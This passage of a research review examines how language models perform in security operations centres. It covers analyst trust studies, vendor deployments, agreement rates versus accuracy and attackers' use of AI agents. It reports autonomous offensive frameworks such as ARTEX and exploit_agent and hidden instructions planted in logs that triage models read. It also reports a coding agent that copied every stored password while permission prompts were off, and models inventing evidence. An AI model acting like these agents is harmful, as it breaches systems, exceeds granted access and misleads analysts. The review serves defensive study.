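Banstola and colleagues found that analysts were reluctant to use the agent while it reported search results only as text. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and use grew from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. Other changes and growing familiarity probably contributed. Still, a screenshot lets analysts check a claim without repeating the search, and a text-only model could not have fabricated the image. Analysts cannot tell from a screenshot whether the agent failed to make a search it should have made.

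Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Reasons in plain language | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
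| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence score with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Plain-language reasons were the fastest to use, but novices tended to trust them too much. This matters because language models produce prose most easily. Explanations of what would have changed the verdict took more time and effort to use, apparently because people examined them more closely. The difference between the two best styles could be due to chance.

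Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The study had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether any style was better than no advice. It also does not separate out the cases in which the advice was wrong. Those cases would show whether an explanation helps people notice a mistake or merely persuades them.

A confidence score may be more useful if the display also accounts for how harmful mistakes are. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose adding a recommendation based on a cost threshold like the one described earlier. In their simulation, a misleading confidence display led to more missed attacks, but this result follows from their assumption that analysts who saw it would escalate only at 70% or above, instead of the usual 50%. They have designed a study with people but not reported running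 it.

A medical study gives some reason to doubt that explanations alone will protect analysts. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the system's advice did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

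## What deployments and practitioners report

Live use tests a model on a real volume of alerts, incomplete logs and unusual software, which benchmarks reproduce poorly. But unlike the researchers in the experiments with analysts, a working SOC doesn't know the right answer to every alert. When a model or an analyst closes an alert about a real attack, the ticket looks like thousands of correctly closed ones, and nobody learns of the mistake unless the attack is discovered some other way. Most field reports therefore give the time saved or the rate of agreement with analysts, and very few give recall.

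Mean time to detect, which many SOCs track, also leaves out missed attacks. It is an average over only the incidents that the SOC detected, so a missed attack can't make the average worse.

### Time saved at a telecom operator

InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* is one of the most detailed accounts of a deployment. It describes a system of language-model agents that protects the core of a 5G mobile network. Its author, Willem Berroubache, is a security architect at the French operator Orange.

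A conventional anomaly detector scores the network's activity records and passes only the unusual ones to the language models. A triage agent classifies these records, a second agent drafts a detection rule, and a third proposes a way to contain the threat. A reviewer agent then checks each proposal against a fixed policy written in ordinary code. Depending on the result, the system carries out the proposal, rejects it or sends it to an analyst. The language models in this design write additional signatures rather than replace them.

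Berroubache reports that average detection and response times both fell by about 40% compared with the operator's previous system on the same classes of incident. The agents also produced more than 80 detection rules, and the human work needed for a new rule fell from about three hours to fifteen minutes. That saving applies to writing one rule, not to the SOC's work as a whole. He says nobody would previously have written these rules, so at fifteen minutes each they improved coverage but added about 20 hours to the team's work.

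The figures don't show how much coverage the rules added. They come from an internal benchmark and the operator's own records, and Berroubache doesn't say how many incidents they cover, how many attacks the system missed or how many false alarms the new rules raise. The deployment's status is also unclear. The InfoQ article calls the design a current production pattern, but in CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (June 2026), Berroubache described a system of the same design as still in development, with a rollout under way.

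The fixed policy is a sensible safeguard, but its one weak point is that it relies partly on the proposing agent's own estimates of its confidence and of how much customer traffic a mistake could affect. If the agent is confidently wrong, the policy can work as designed and still approve a harmful action.

### Time saved at Microsoft's customers

A Microsoft study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), compared 89 organisations that had started using the company's Security Copilot assistant with 88 similar ones that had not. The assistant summarises incidents, explains suspicious scripts and writes log searches, but an analyst still makes the decisions. The data covered 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024.

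In the third month after adoption, organisations using the assistant resolved incidents about 30% faster than expected from the comparison group. There was no clear difference in the first two months. The third-month result was only just statistically significant, and under one alternative set of assumptions it fell to 23% and was no longer significant. The researchers also point out that an organisation may buy the assistant because its security budget has grown, so new staff or training could explain part of the improvement.

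The study counts an incident as resolved when an analyst marks it resolved, even if the verdict was wrong. An assistant that made analysts careless would therefore also have shortened the time to resolution. The trials described earlier give some reason to think accuracy did not fall, but these field data don't measure it.

### A detection agent that customers grade

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports the precision of a language-model detector in live use, which is published less often. Microsoft runs the detector, an agent, for tens of thousands of organisations. It starts from an incident that existing alerts have raised and looks for parts of the attack that those alerts missed. The agent chooses which logs to search and builds a timeline of what the affected people and machines did. It then lists possible explanations, including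 harmless ones, and gathers evidence for and against each. If it finds malicious activity that no alert covers, it raises a new alert.

Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of these alerts and accepted 871, a precision of 80%. Precision was 73% for alerts about the initial break-in, when there is less evidence. The agent raised an alert in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. The median investigation took 28 minutes, and the median model cost was $2.04. Including investigations that raised no alert, the model cost was roughly $14 for each incident with a new alert.

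That is good performance for a detector on live data, though the grades come from only 208 organisations that chose to give them. Customers may be more likely to grade alerts that were obviously right or especially annoying, and they can be wrong about what happened on their own networks.

Customer grades don't cover attacks the agent missed, so Freitas and Gharib measured recall offline. They took ten complex incidents, removed every alert about one stage of the attack, and checked whether the agent could find that stage in the remaining records. With GPT-5.4, the agent reached 97% precision and 66% recall. A simpler version, in which the model judged each line of the timeline separately, reached 64% precision and 44% recall, so the investigation procedure helped.

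The live system used an older model, GPT-4.1, which may explain part of the difference between 97% and 80% precision. The ten incidents were also known to be serious attacks, so they probably contained less harmless activity that the agent could mistake for an attack. The 66% recall covers only activity that Microsoft's other detectors had caught before the researchers hid the alerts from those detectors. The agent needs an alert to start from, so it could not investigate an intrusion that set off none.

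### Why agreement with analysts is not accuracy

Security companies often test a triage model against their analysts' past decisions. Suppose a security operations center receives 1,000 alerts, of which ten come from real attacks, and its analysts escalate six of the ten and close everything else. A model that copies the analysts has 100% agreement but 60% recall. If another model also escalates the four alerts that the analysts missed, the test counts four errors.

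Training on past decisions can also preserve mistakes. CrowdStrike says that every triage decision by its monitoring service's analysts helps train its models. These decisions are valuable examples, but an attack that analysts mistakenly dismissed enters the data as a harmless event. If analysts see a model's verdict before they decide, they tend to defer to it, which raises the agreement rate further without making the analysts or the model more accurate.

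The best-documented case is CrowdStrike's reasoning model for Windows alerts, which the company's August 2026 post, described earlier, credits with closing 65% of false alarms at 98% precision. The paper behind the post, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, shows that the two figures come from different data. The researchers trained the model on eight weeks of alerts that analysts had labelled, chose its confidence thresholds on the next two weeks and tested it on the week after that:

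| Model and confidence setting | Precision of closures when thresholds were chosen | Precision in the test week | False alarms closed in the test week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, high | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Direct answer, high | 98.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Direct answer, medium | 95.7% | 89.2% | 75.6% |

Of the alerts that the reasoning model would have closed in the test week, analysts had called about one in eleven malicious, not one in 50. Judging by the mix of alerts in a smaller sample from the same week, the model would have closed about 4% of the malicious alerts, or roughly 1,100.

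CrowdStrike compares the first two rows of the table and reports a gain of 43 percentage points at the same high precision. But only the direct-answer model kept that precision in the test week. It is fairer to compare the reasoning model with the direct-answer model's medium setting, which had almost the same precision in practice and closed more false alarms. The reasoning model was better at picking out real threats, finding 53% of them against 35% to 46% for the direct-answer model, while both stayed at about 98–99% precision.

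In the same paper, Khanna and colleagues used software to search for the instructions that best matched the analysts' labels. The search produced instructions with fixed cut-offs, such as calling an alert benign if the program was common enough, and these agreed with the analysts 87.5% of the time on the validation data. The researchers rejected them as brittle and unhelpful to analysts, but after all further training the final model reached only 87.7% on a sample of the same data. A few thresholds, which an ordinary rule engine can apply, could evidently reproduce much of the analysts' labelling, which is another reason for caution about agreement rates.

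General-purpose models agreed with the analysts much less. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the analysts' labels on 67% of a sample of 1,000 alerts, and labeled more than half of the malicious ones benign. It had not been trained on this SOC's decisions and apparently could not search for more evidence. Some of the gap may also reflect local conventions about what counts as malicious, which a model can learn only from that SOC's examples.

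None of this was live use. When CrowdStrike (2025) announced its earlier triage model, a deployed product, it claimed that the model saved each customer an average of more than 40 hours of manual work a week. That may be right, but hours saved don't measure accuracy, because wrongly closing an alert about a real attack saves as much work as correctly closing a false alarm.

### Genuine alerts taken for false alarms

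There seems to be no detailed public account of a break-in that succeeded because a language model closed the alert about it. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because someone would have to discover the attack another way, trace it to the closed alert and be willing to publish what they found.

People have mistaken real alerts for false alarms. In March 2023, attackers planted malicious code in the desktop application of 3CX, which makes business phone software. Customers reported on the company's support forum that their security software was flagging the application, and some suspected a false alarm. This was a reasonable guess, because the program came from a trusted supplier and carried a valid digital signature. About a week after the first reports, CrowdStrike publicly identified the activity as an attack.

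The detectors had worked, and the failure was in triage. A language model would not necessarily have done better, because the usual signs of legitimacy were misleading. If a company had trained a triage model on its analysts' decisions from that week, the model might have learned to close these alerts. But a system that compared alerts across many customers might have detected sooner that the same update was behaving suspiciously everywhere.

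### What practitioners use models for

Practitioners' accounts show where they have found language models useful enough to keep. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three Reddit cybersecurity forums.

Triage and incident response were the most discussed uses, appearing in 43% of the posts that mentioned a use. But among posts from people who said they were already using a model, only 18% were about triage and response, compared with 28% about writing scripts and log searches and 26% about reports and other documents. A user can run a script or read a summary to see whether it is right, but checking that an alert was harmless can take as long as investigating it from scratch.

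According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, 45 analysts at one security operations center sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They most often asked it to explain a command (31%) or to write and edit text (22%). Only some of the analysts kept using it.

Opinions on the forums depended strongly on the subject:

| Subject | Positive posts | Negative posts |
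|---|---|---|
| What models can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

Many of the complaints about reliability were based on experience, including complaints that models invented evidence for a wrong conclusion. Reports about speed varied widely. One senior analyst said that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two, while another practitioner said that correcting a model took nearly four times as much effort as dealing with incidents.

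Eighteen posts praised models for removing false alarms. Nath and colleagues found this surprising, because practitioners had worried about earlier machine-learning tools missing attacks. The praise is believable but one-sided, since analysts notice immediately when their alert queue is shorter but may never notice that a real attack was removed from it.

Most practitioners let models gather evidence, suggest a verdict and sometimes close low-impact alerts, but wanted a person to approve any action that affected an important system. Only five posts described letting a model handle a whole class of tasks unsupervised. One came from a self-described head of security whose system isolates machines and disables accounts by itself.

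These figures count posts rather than people, and the researchers could not verify anyone's job. They note that Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than their colleagues. Most of the posts are more than a year old, and practitioners may trust newer models with more tasks. Among posts that discussed adoption, the share describing active use had already risen from 27% in the year to September 2024 to 58% in the following year, although the first figure is based on only 26 posts.

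### How many SOCs use AI

No representative survey of language models in SOCs appears to exist. The *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (Elastic, 2026), by the security training organisation SANS, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security staff by the vendor Prophet Security, found that 40% said they run AI in their SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. The 79% probably includes SOCs where analysts use a chatbot on their own initiative, which would explain much of the difference between the surveys.

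Kohgadai reports that 46% of the teams that had built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them. Prophet sells a ready-made alternative, so it has an interest in that finding.

Official statistics have better samples but cover a broader category. Spain's statistics office, INE, reports that 27% of companies use AI for computer security. This is apparently a share of the companies that use AI at all, because only 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The INE figure also includes older kinds of machine learning, so it is weak evidence of how many companies use language models for security.

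The surveys are more useful for showing what happens without a model. In the Prophet survey, teams left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, 2026). *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the uninvestigated share at nearly half in many organisations. A survey commissioned by another vendor, Crogl, puts it at more than half (TechSpective, *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day*, 2026).

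Two of these figures come from vendors that sell a remedy for the problem, but according to all of the figures, many alerts are never reviewed. Even a model with mediocre recall would be an improvement for those alerts, as long as analysts keep handling the alerts they now investigate properly.

### Alerts from companies' own AI tools

Language models are also adding to the number of security alerts. Employees now run coding agents that open command shells, read stored passwords and download software, much as an intruder would. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) examined about 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, which sells automated triage. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, came from the use of AI tools, and the monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

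The increase is large, but a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would still receive only about four of this kind. Intezer also added customers during the period, which may explain some of the growth in volume.

Fishbein classed 94.1% of these alerts as noise, 5.8% as risky behaviour and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. The confirmed attacks were mostly fraudulent emails that used the names of well-known AI companies, and none was carried out by a company's own agent. Most of the noise came from rules that people had written before coding agents existed. For example, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude application set off ransomware alerts at several companies.

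Intezer's software automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, escalated 5.4% to an analyst and left the rest for follow-up. Fishbein does not say whether the closed alerts included any of the 15 attacks or the roughly 4,200 cases of risky behaviour. That information would have given a rare field estimate of how often automatic triage closes important alerts, although Intezer would still have been checking its own verdicts.

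The risky cases are harder to handle than the noise. In one, an agent that needed a single login token copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file. Many agents ran with permission prompts switched off, so they could act without asking the user. No attacker was involved, but one who got malicious instructions or code to such an agent could do the same.

Analysts have long treated suspicious activity that a computer's owner didn't know about as a likely sign of an intruder, but now the owner's coding agent may have caused it. A SOC could remove most of these false alarms by exempting known agents from its rules, but it would then get no alert from those rules when someone hijacks one. Fishbein recommends running agents in an isolated environment with limited access, which also makes their activity easier to tell apart from the employee's. The SOC could then relax a noisy rule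 only inside that environment.

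## Incident reports of attackers using language models

Attackers also use AI agents, and investigators have published a growing number of reports about them. These reports matter for signature-based detection because a signature works only while attackers keep doing something it describes. They are weaker evidence than a controlled test, because investigators reconstruct an attack from the traces that survive and usually can't tell how the same attacker would have done without AI.

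### What the public record counts

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, keeps a public list called *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026). On 17 November 2026, it contained 289 attacks reported since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
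| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In 92 cases, AI "did attack work", meaning that it carried out part of the attack itself instead of only helping a person with tasks such as writing an email. It ran 25 of these attacks on its own and worked semi-autonomously in the other 67.

Miessler grades each entry by the evidence that AI was involved:

- *Confirmed* (146 entries): the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as usage records or recovered prompts.
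- *Strong* (110): a credible security company or agency infers the use of AI from traces such as code that a model appears to have written.
- *Suspected* (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's own claim.

A high grade doesn't mean the attack was serious or succeeded. The total counts published operations rather than attacks, so a campaign against hundreds of organisations counts once, as does a single phone call with a cloned voice. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces, which leave little for an intrusion detection system to analyse. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers. Miessler warns that the figures "show what got noticed and written up".

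The rise from 80 entries to 177 could therefore come from more attacks, more interest in reporting them, or both. Miessler had also been building the site for only a few weeks when he announced it in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), and recent reports are probably easier to find than old ones. More reporting alone doesn't explain the growing share of cases in which AI did attack work as easily, though a security company has more reason to publish a case about an autonomous agent than one about a well-written email.

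The US cybersecurity agency CISA has confirmed "numerous" incidents involving AI attack tools, but a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). People can blame AI too readily. A series of outages hit American banks, airports and online services in mid-November, just as the FBI issued a warning about one of these tools. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting the outages to the tool.

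In a study of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic found that 54 (6.5%) had used AI to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts the company's scoring system rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Use of AI for phishing fell, while its use for finding valid accounts inside a network rose. The study covers only users Anthropic caught, and attackers who run open models on private machines leave no records with a provider.

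### Agents that carry out whole stages

Google publishes a quarterly report on attackers' use of AI, based partly on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response unit. In September 2026, the report described a criminal who had used AI agents to build and launch a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said it was safe to assume that every attacker now used AI in some way (ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). If he is right, almost every attack will soon count as "AI-assisted", and how much of the work the AI did will matter more.

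At that time, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. It reported one two months later, in the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Investigators had found the system, which Google calls exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. It monitored patches to popular web applications, inferred which flaw each patch fixed, and wrote and launched an attack. In *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Markovic (2026) reports that no person took part in these steps. Comments in the code were in Russian, and data from victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

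Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from end to end. The sentence Otto quotes from Google supports a narrower claim, that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Those are early stages of an intrusion, and after exploiting a flaw, an attacker still has to find and take something of value. A comment in the system's configuration also called it a "pilot". The server held stolen data, so the operator had real victims, but the data alone does not show which of them the automated system had breached.

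In other intrusions, agents ran some stages while people directed the attack. Google saw criminals and suspected Chinese spies use publicly available attack frameworks against targets including an American aerospace organisation. The frameworks could find and exploit simple weaknesses and change tactics based on how the target responded.

Many automated attempts fail. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker whose autonomous attacks all failed at authentication barriers, but who stole data through manual attacks.

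In 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-linked group had used its models in an espionage campaign, and claimed that the attack was 90% autonomous. Researchers questioned that claim, according to headlines collected by the AI Incident Database.

### The FBI's alert about ARTEX

ARTEX, the best-known of these frameworks, was meant for penetration testing, which looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. Its developer released it in July 2026. By August, criminals were using it against banks, governments, hospitals and other organisations, according to the FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026). Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX against financial institutions and took personal information about roughly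 67,000 people.

Another of the FBI's examples is less certain. The alert describes an attack on customers of a cloud backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced the alert six days later, but in that version the attack had led to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. The FBI probably corrected the text, in which case the attackers may have tried to log in to the accounts without succeeding.

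The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives a later count of 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count measures the tool's spread, not the number of attackers.

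The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, but this may be somewhat overstated for now. In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026), Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint says that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn how to run such frameworks. He expects a bigger change if criminals start selling access to ready-made services.

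The FBI found that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may trigger alerts, but works so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate a response.

### Thirteen minutes at an internet provider

Microsoft published a timeline of one such intrusion on 1 December 2026. The attacker had entered a Linux server at an unnamed internet provider. About seven minutes after the first recovered command, the attacker was querying subscriber records, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes, the attacker had put remote-control scripts on three other servers. When a login or connection failed, the attacker quickly tried another way, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

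Much of this work ran in parallel, and data collection continued while the attacker spread to more servers. The provider contained the intrusion within a few hours of the first recorded contact with the attacker's control panel. These timings don't include any earlier preparation.

The compromised machines had communicated with an address that hosted CyberStrikeAI, another penetration-testing framework. Microsoft concluded that the attacker controlled a copy of it, but could not determine how the work was divided between the person and the AI. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), however, describes one step as autonomous. The rapid corrections are consistent with that, but a skilled person with prepared scripts can also work quickly.

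Whoever did the work, seven minutes is very little time for a SOC. The response times given in earlier sections make a rough comparison possible:

| Event | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Google's triage agent reaches a verdict, on average | about 6 |
| *Attacker queries subscriber records* | *about 7* |
| Automatic containment in Canale's simulation, median | 8.9 |
| *Attacker has scripts on three more servers* | *13* |
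| Microsoft's detection agent finishes an investigation, median | 28 |
| Containment by a simulated analyst, median | 28.7 |

The attacker's times run from the first recovered command, while Google's six minutes run from an alert and include a default five-minute wait for late log entries, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, an agent that investigates for 28 minutes could not have prevented the first theft of data here, however accurate its verdict. The five-minute wait is sensible for most alerts, but here it would have used up most of the time available.

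### Malware that asks a model for new code

A signature can match a file's contents, a program's behavior, or its network traffic. Changing a program's code mainly affects signatures that match file contents, because a rule written for one copy of a file may not match the next.

In November 2025, Google reported the first malware families it had seen that called a language model while running. Some could generate malicious scripts on demand and disguise their own code to avoid detection. Google considered the technique "still nascent". In February 2026, Google described experimental use of Gemini by another family, HONESTCUE, which prompted the model for code to download and run the next part of an attack.

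Later reports are mostly about agents that direct an intrusion from the attacker's side, which may be easier than building a model into malware. Code can still change during these attacks. Otto reports that Italy's cybersecurity agency observed a system of six agents that broke into large numbers of machines within hours and in some cases wrote new malicious code as it went to get past security tools.

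These cases are good evidence that attackers are trying to weaken file signatures with AI, but much weaker evidence of how well it works, because a program can rewrite itself and still be detected. Malware that changes its own code is decades old, and security companies responded to it by watching what programs do as well as what their files contain. A language model can make more varied changes than older methods, but the new code still has to do something useful to the attacker, and a detector can look for that behaviour. If the malware uses an outside model, a detector can also look for its contact with the model, which is unusual for many programs.

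### Which signatures still work

Signatures for familiar behaviour should remain more effective. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that the frameworks do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Microsoft called the techniques at the internet provider "largely familiar". Google found that attackers were still using stolen login details and unpatched systems. A rule that already detects one of these techniques works the same way whether a person or an agent is using it.

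Some attacks may become easier to detect. Google says that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in traffic and code. A program that tried one password a second would trigger the first section's rule of ten failures in five minutes after about ten seconds. CISA recommends watching for high-volume bursts of activity.

However, investigators can describe only the intrusions they find. If some attackers have used agents quietly, their attacks are less likely to be in these reports, so attacks using agents are probably less noisy overall than the reported ones. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the tools and models improve.

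In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI warns that attackers are hijacking the accounts that software uses to log in to other software. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The attackers' activity blends into normal business operations. Signatures have always had trouble detecting attackers who use valid logins, and anomaly detection may not do much better if the account normally makes thousands of requests an hour. The FBI describes some general signs of an AI agent at work, including very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. A rule could check for some of these, but legitimate automation can also retry quickly.

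The FBI also published internet addresses and other traces of the attacks, which organisations can turn into signatures. It advised them to check an address before blocking it, because a cloud provider may since have reassigned it to a harmless customer. A signature based on a reassigned address can miss the attacker and raise false alarms about the new customer.

Newly disclosed flaws create a more serious gap, because attackers may exploit one before anybody has written a rule for it. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software in late August, before the flaws were disclosed. Riley (2026) recounts in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that security researchers then used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on language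 models for its exploits hit hundreds of organisations. At one, the attacker gained control of the central accounts system within minutes.

Defenders can have a model draft a rule from the same disclosure, but they still have to test it, while an attacker can launch an exploit even if it fails on most targets. The hundreds of non-working PHP exploits make the defenders' work harder, because a rule based on one of them may never match a real attack.

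### Why speed may matter more than novelty

The reports suggest that AI strains defenders mainly by increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Most of the attacks use known techniques against known weaknesses, and many are noisy enough to raise alerts. A SOC can have the right signature, receive the alert and still lose its data because nobody acts within seven minutes. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from research published around the Black Hat security conference in August.

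More attacks mean more work for analysts, even if every attack fails. Suppose a quarter of a SOC's 1,000 daily alerts come from failed attempts, roughly the share in the research that Teuwen and Zambon cite. If automated tools tripled the number of attempts and nothing else changed, analysts would have 1,500 alerts a day to review but no more successful break-ins to find. Each real alert would also wait longer for review, even as attackers work faster.

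This strain appears to extend beyond the SOC. Some security companies have had to turn away victims who asked for help, according to a Reuters report summarised by 佐々山 (2026) in *AIによるサイバー攻撃急増受け、被害者からの支援要請断るセキュリティ企業も*. Canada's government said it might take some public websites offline while it installed patches.

The rise in zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, fits this view less well. Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These counts cover all attackers, so they don't show that AI caused the increase, and August may have been an unusual month. An intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw may still do familiar things afterwards that existing rules can catch. But if the number keeps rising, novel attacks will become a larger part of the problem.

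It is also unclear how much of the speed comes from AI. CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The average had already fallen to 29 minutes in 2025, before the release of ARTEX, and some attackers needed only seconds (OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026)). Ordinary scripts can be very fast, but agents seem to add the ability to recover from an unexpected failure without waiting for a person. The incident reports contain no comparison that would measure this difference, and controlled tests of models' offensive abilities are better suited to measuring it.

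For a SOC, the cause matters less than the time available to respond. Fast attacks are a reason to keep signatures, which can raise an alert almost as soon as an event arrives, and to shorten every step after the alert. In its December notice, the FBI recommends cutting off compromised accounts and machines automatically and having people review the action later. CISA is more cautious and advises organisations to designate people who can carry out containment steps approved and tested in advance. Automatic action can also cause harm, as the wrongful containment in Barnes's simulation suggests.

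The FBI also warns that attackers can hide instructions in material that an organisation's AI tools read, and says that any system reading untrusted outside information must be unable to change system settings without human approval. The same restriction should apply to a triage model, because the logs it reads contain text written by attackers. A precise, well-tested signature is a safer trigger for automatic containment because it doesn't follow instructions hidden in a log entry. The model could then investigate what the signature had stopped, and a person could reverse the action if it was a mistake.

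## Whether the same models help attackers more than defenders

An agent that investigates an intrusion has to read unfamiliar code, query databases it has never seen, work out how machines and accounts connect, and try something else when a search fails. An intruder needs the same skills. Security researchers call such abilities dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack, and the concern about them takes the form of a short argument:

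1. The skills needed to investigate an intrusion overlap with those needed to carry one out.
2. Better general-purpose models have more of both.
3. Attackers can get these models, or ones nearly as good.
4. Better defensive tools therefore come with better attacks.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that attacks improve alongside defences, not that they improve more. Attackers would still have language models if a SOC refused to use them, so the argument matters more for how laboratories release their models than for whether a SOC should use one.

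### How far the skills overlap

Offensive and defensive uses overlap most in the search for software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the abilities that let a security team find and fix a vulnerability can also help someone exploit it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, introduces a model trained for defensive work, but its results show how hard the two uses are to separate. The model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it also reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and developed working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders have a legitimate reason to want working exploits, which are the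 most convincing proof that a flaw is dangerous and so help them decide what to fix first.

Investigating alerts has less in common with attacking. Programming skill helps with both, as the ExCyTIn-Bench results suggested. But triage also depends on knowing what is normal in a particular organisation, and an intruder can often succeed without that knowledge.

### What the capability tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' attack skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines with a planted attack route. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

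AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, has stronger security controls and contains no planted route. The models received a goal and no further help:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
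| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The times and costs are from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With twelve successes in twelve runs, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate on this range is at least 78%. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

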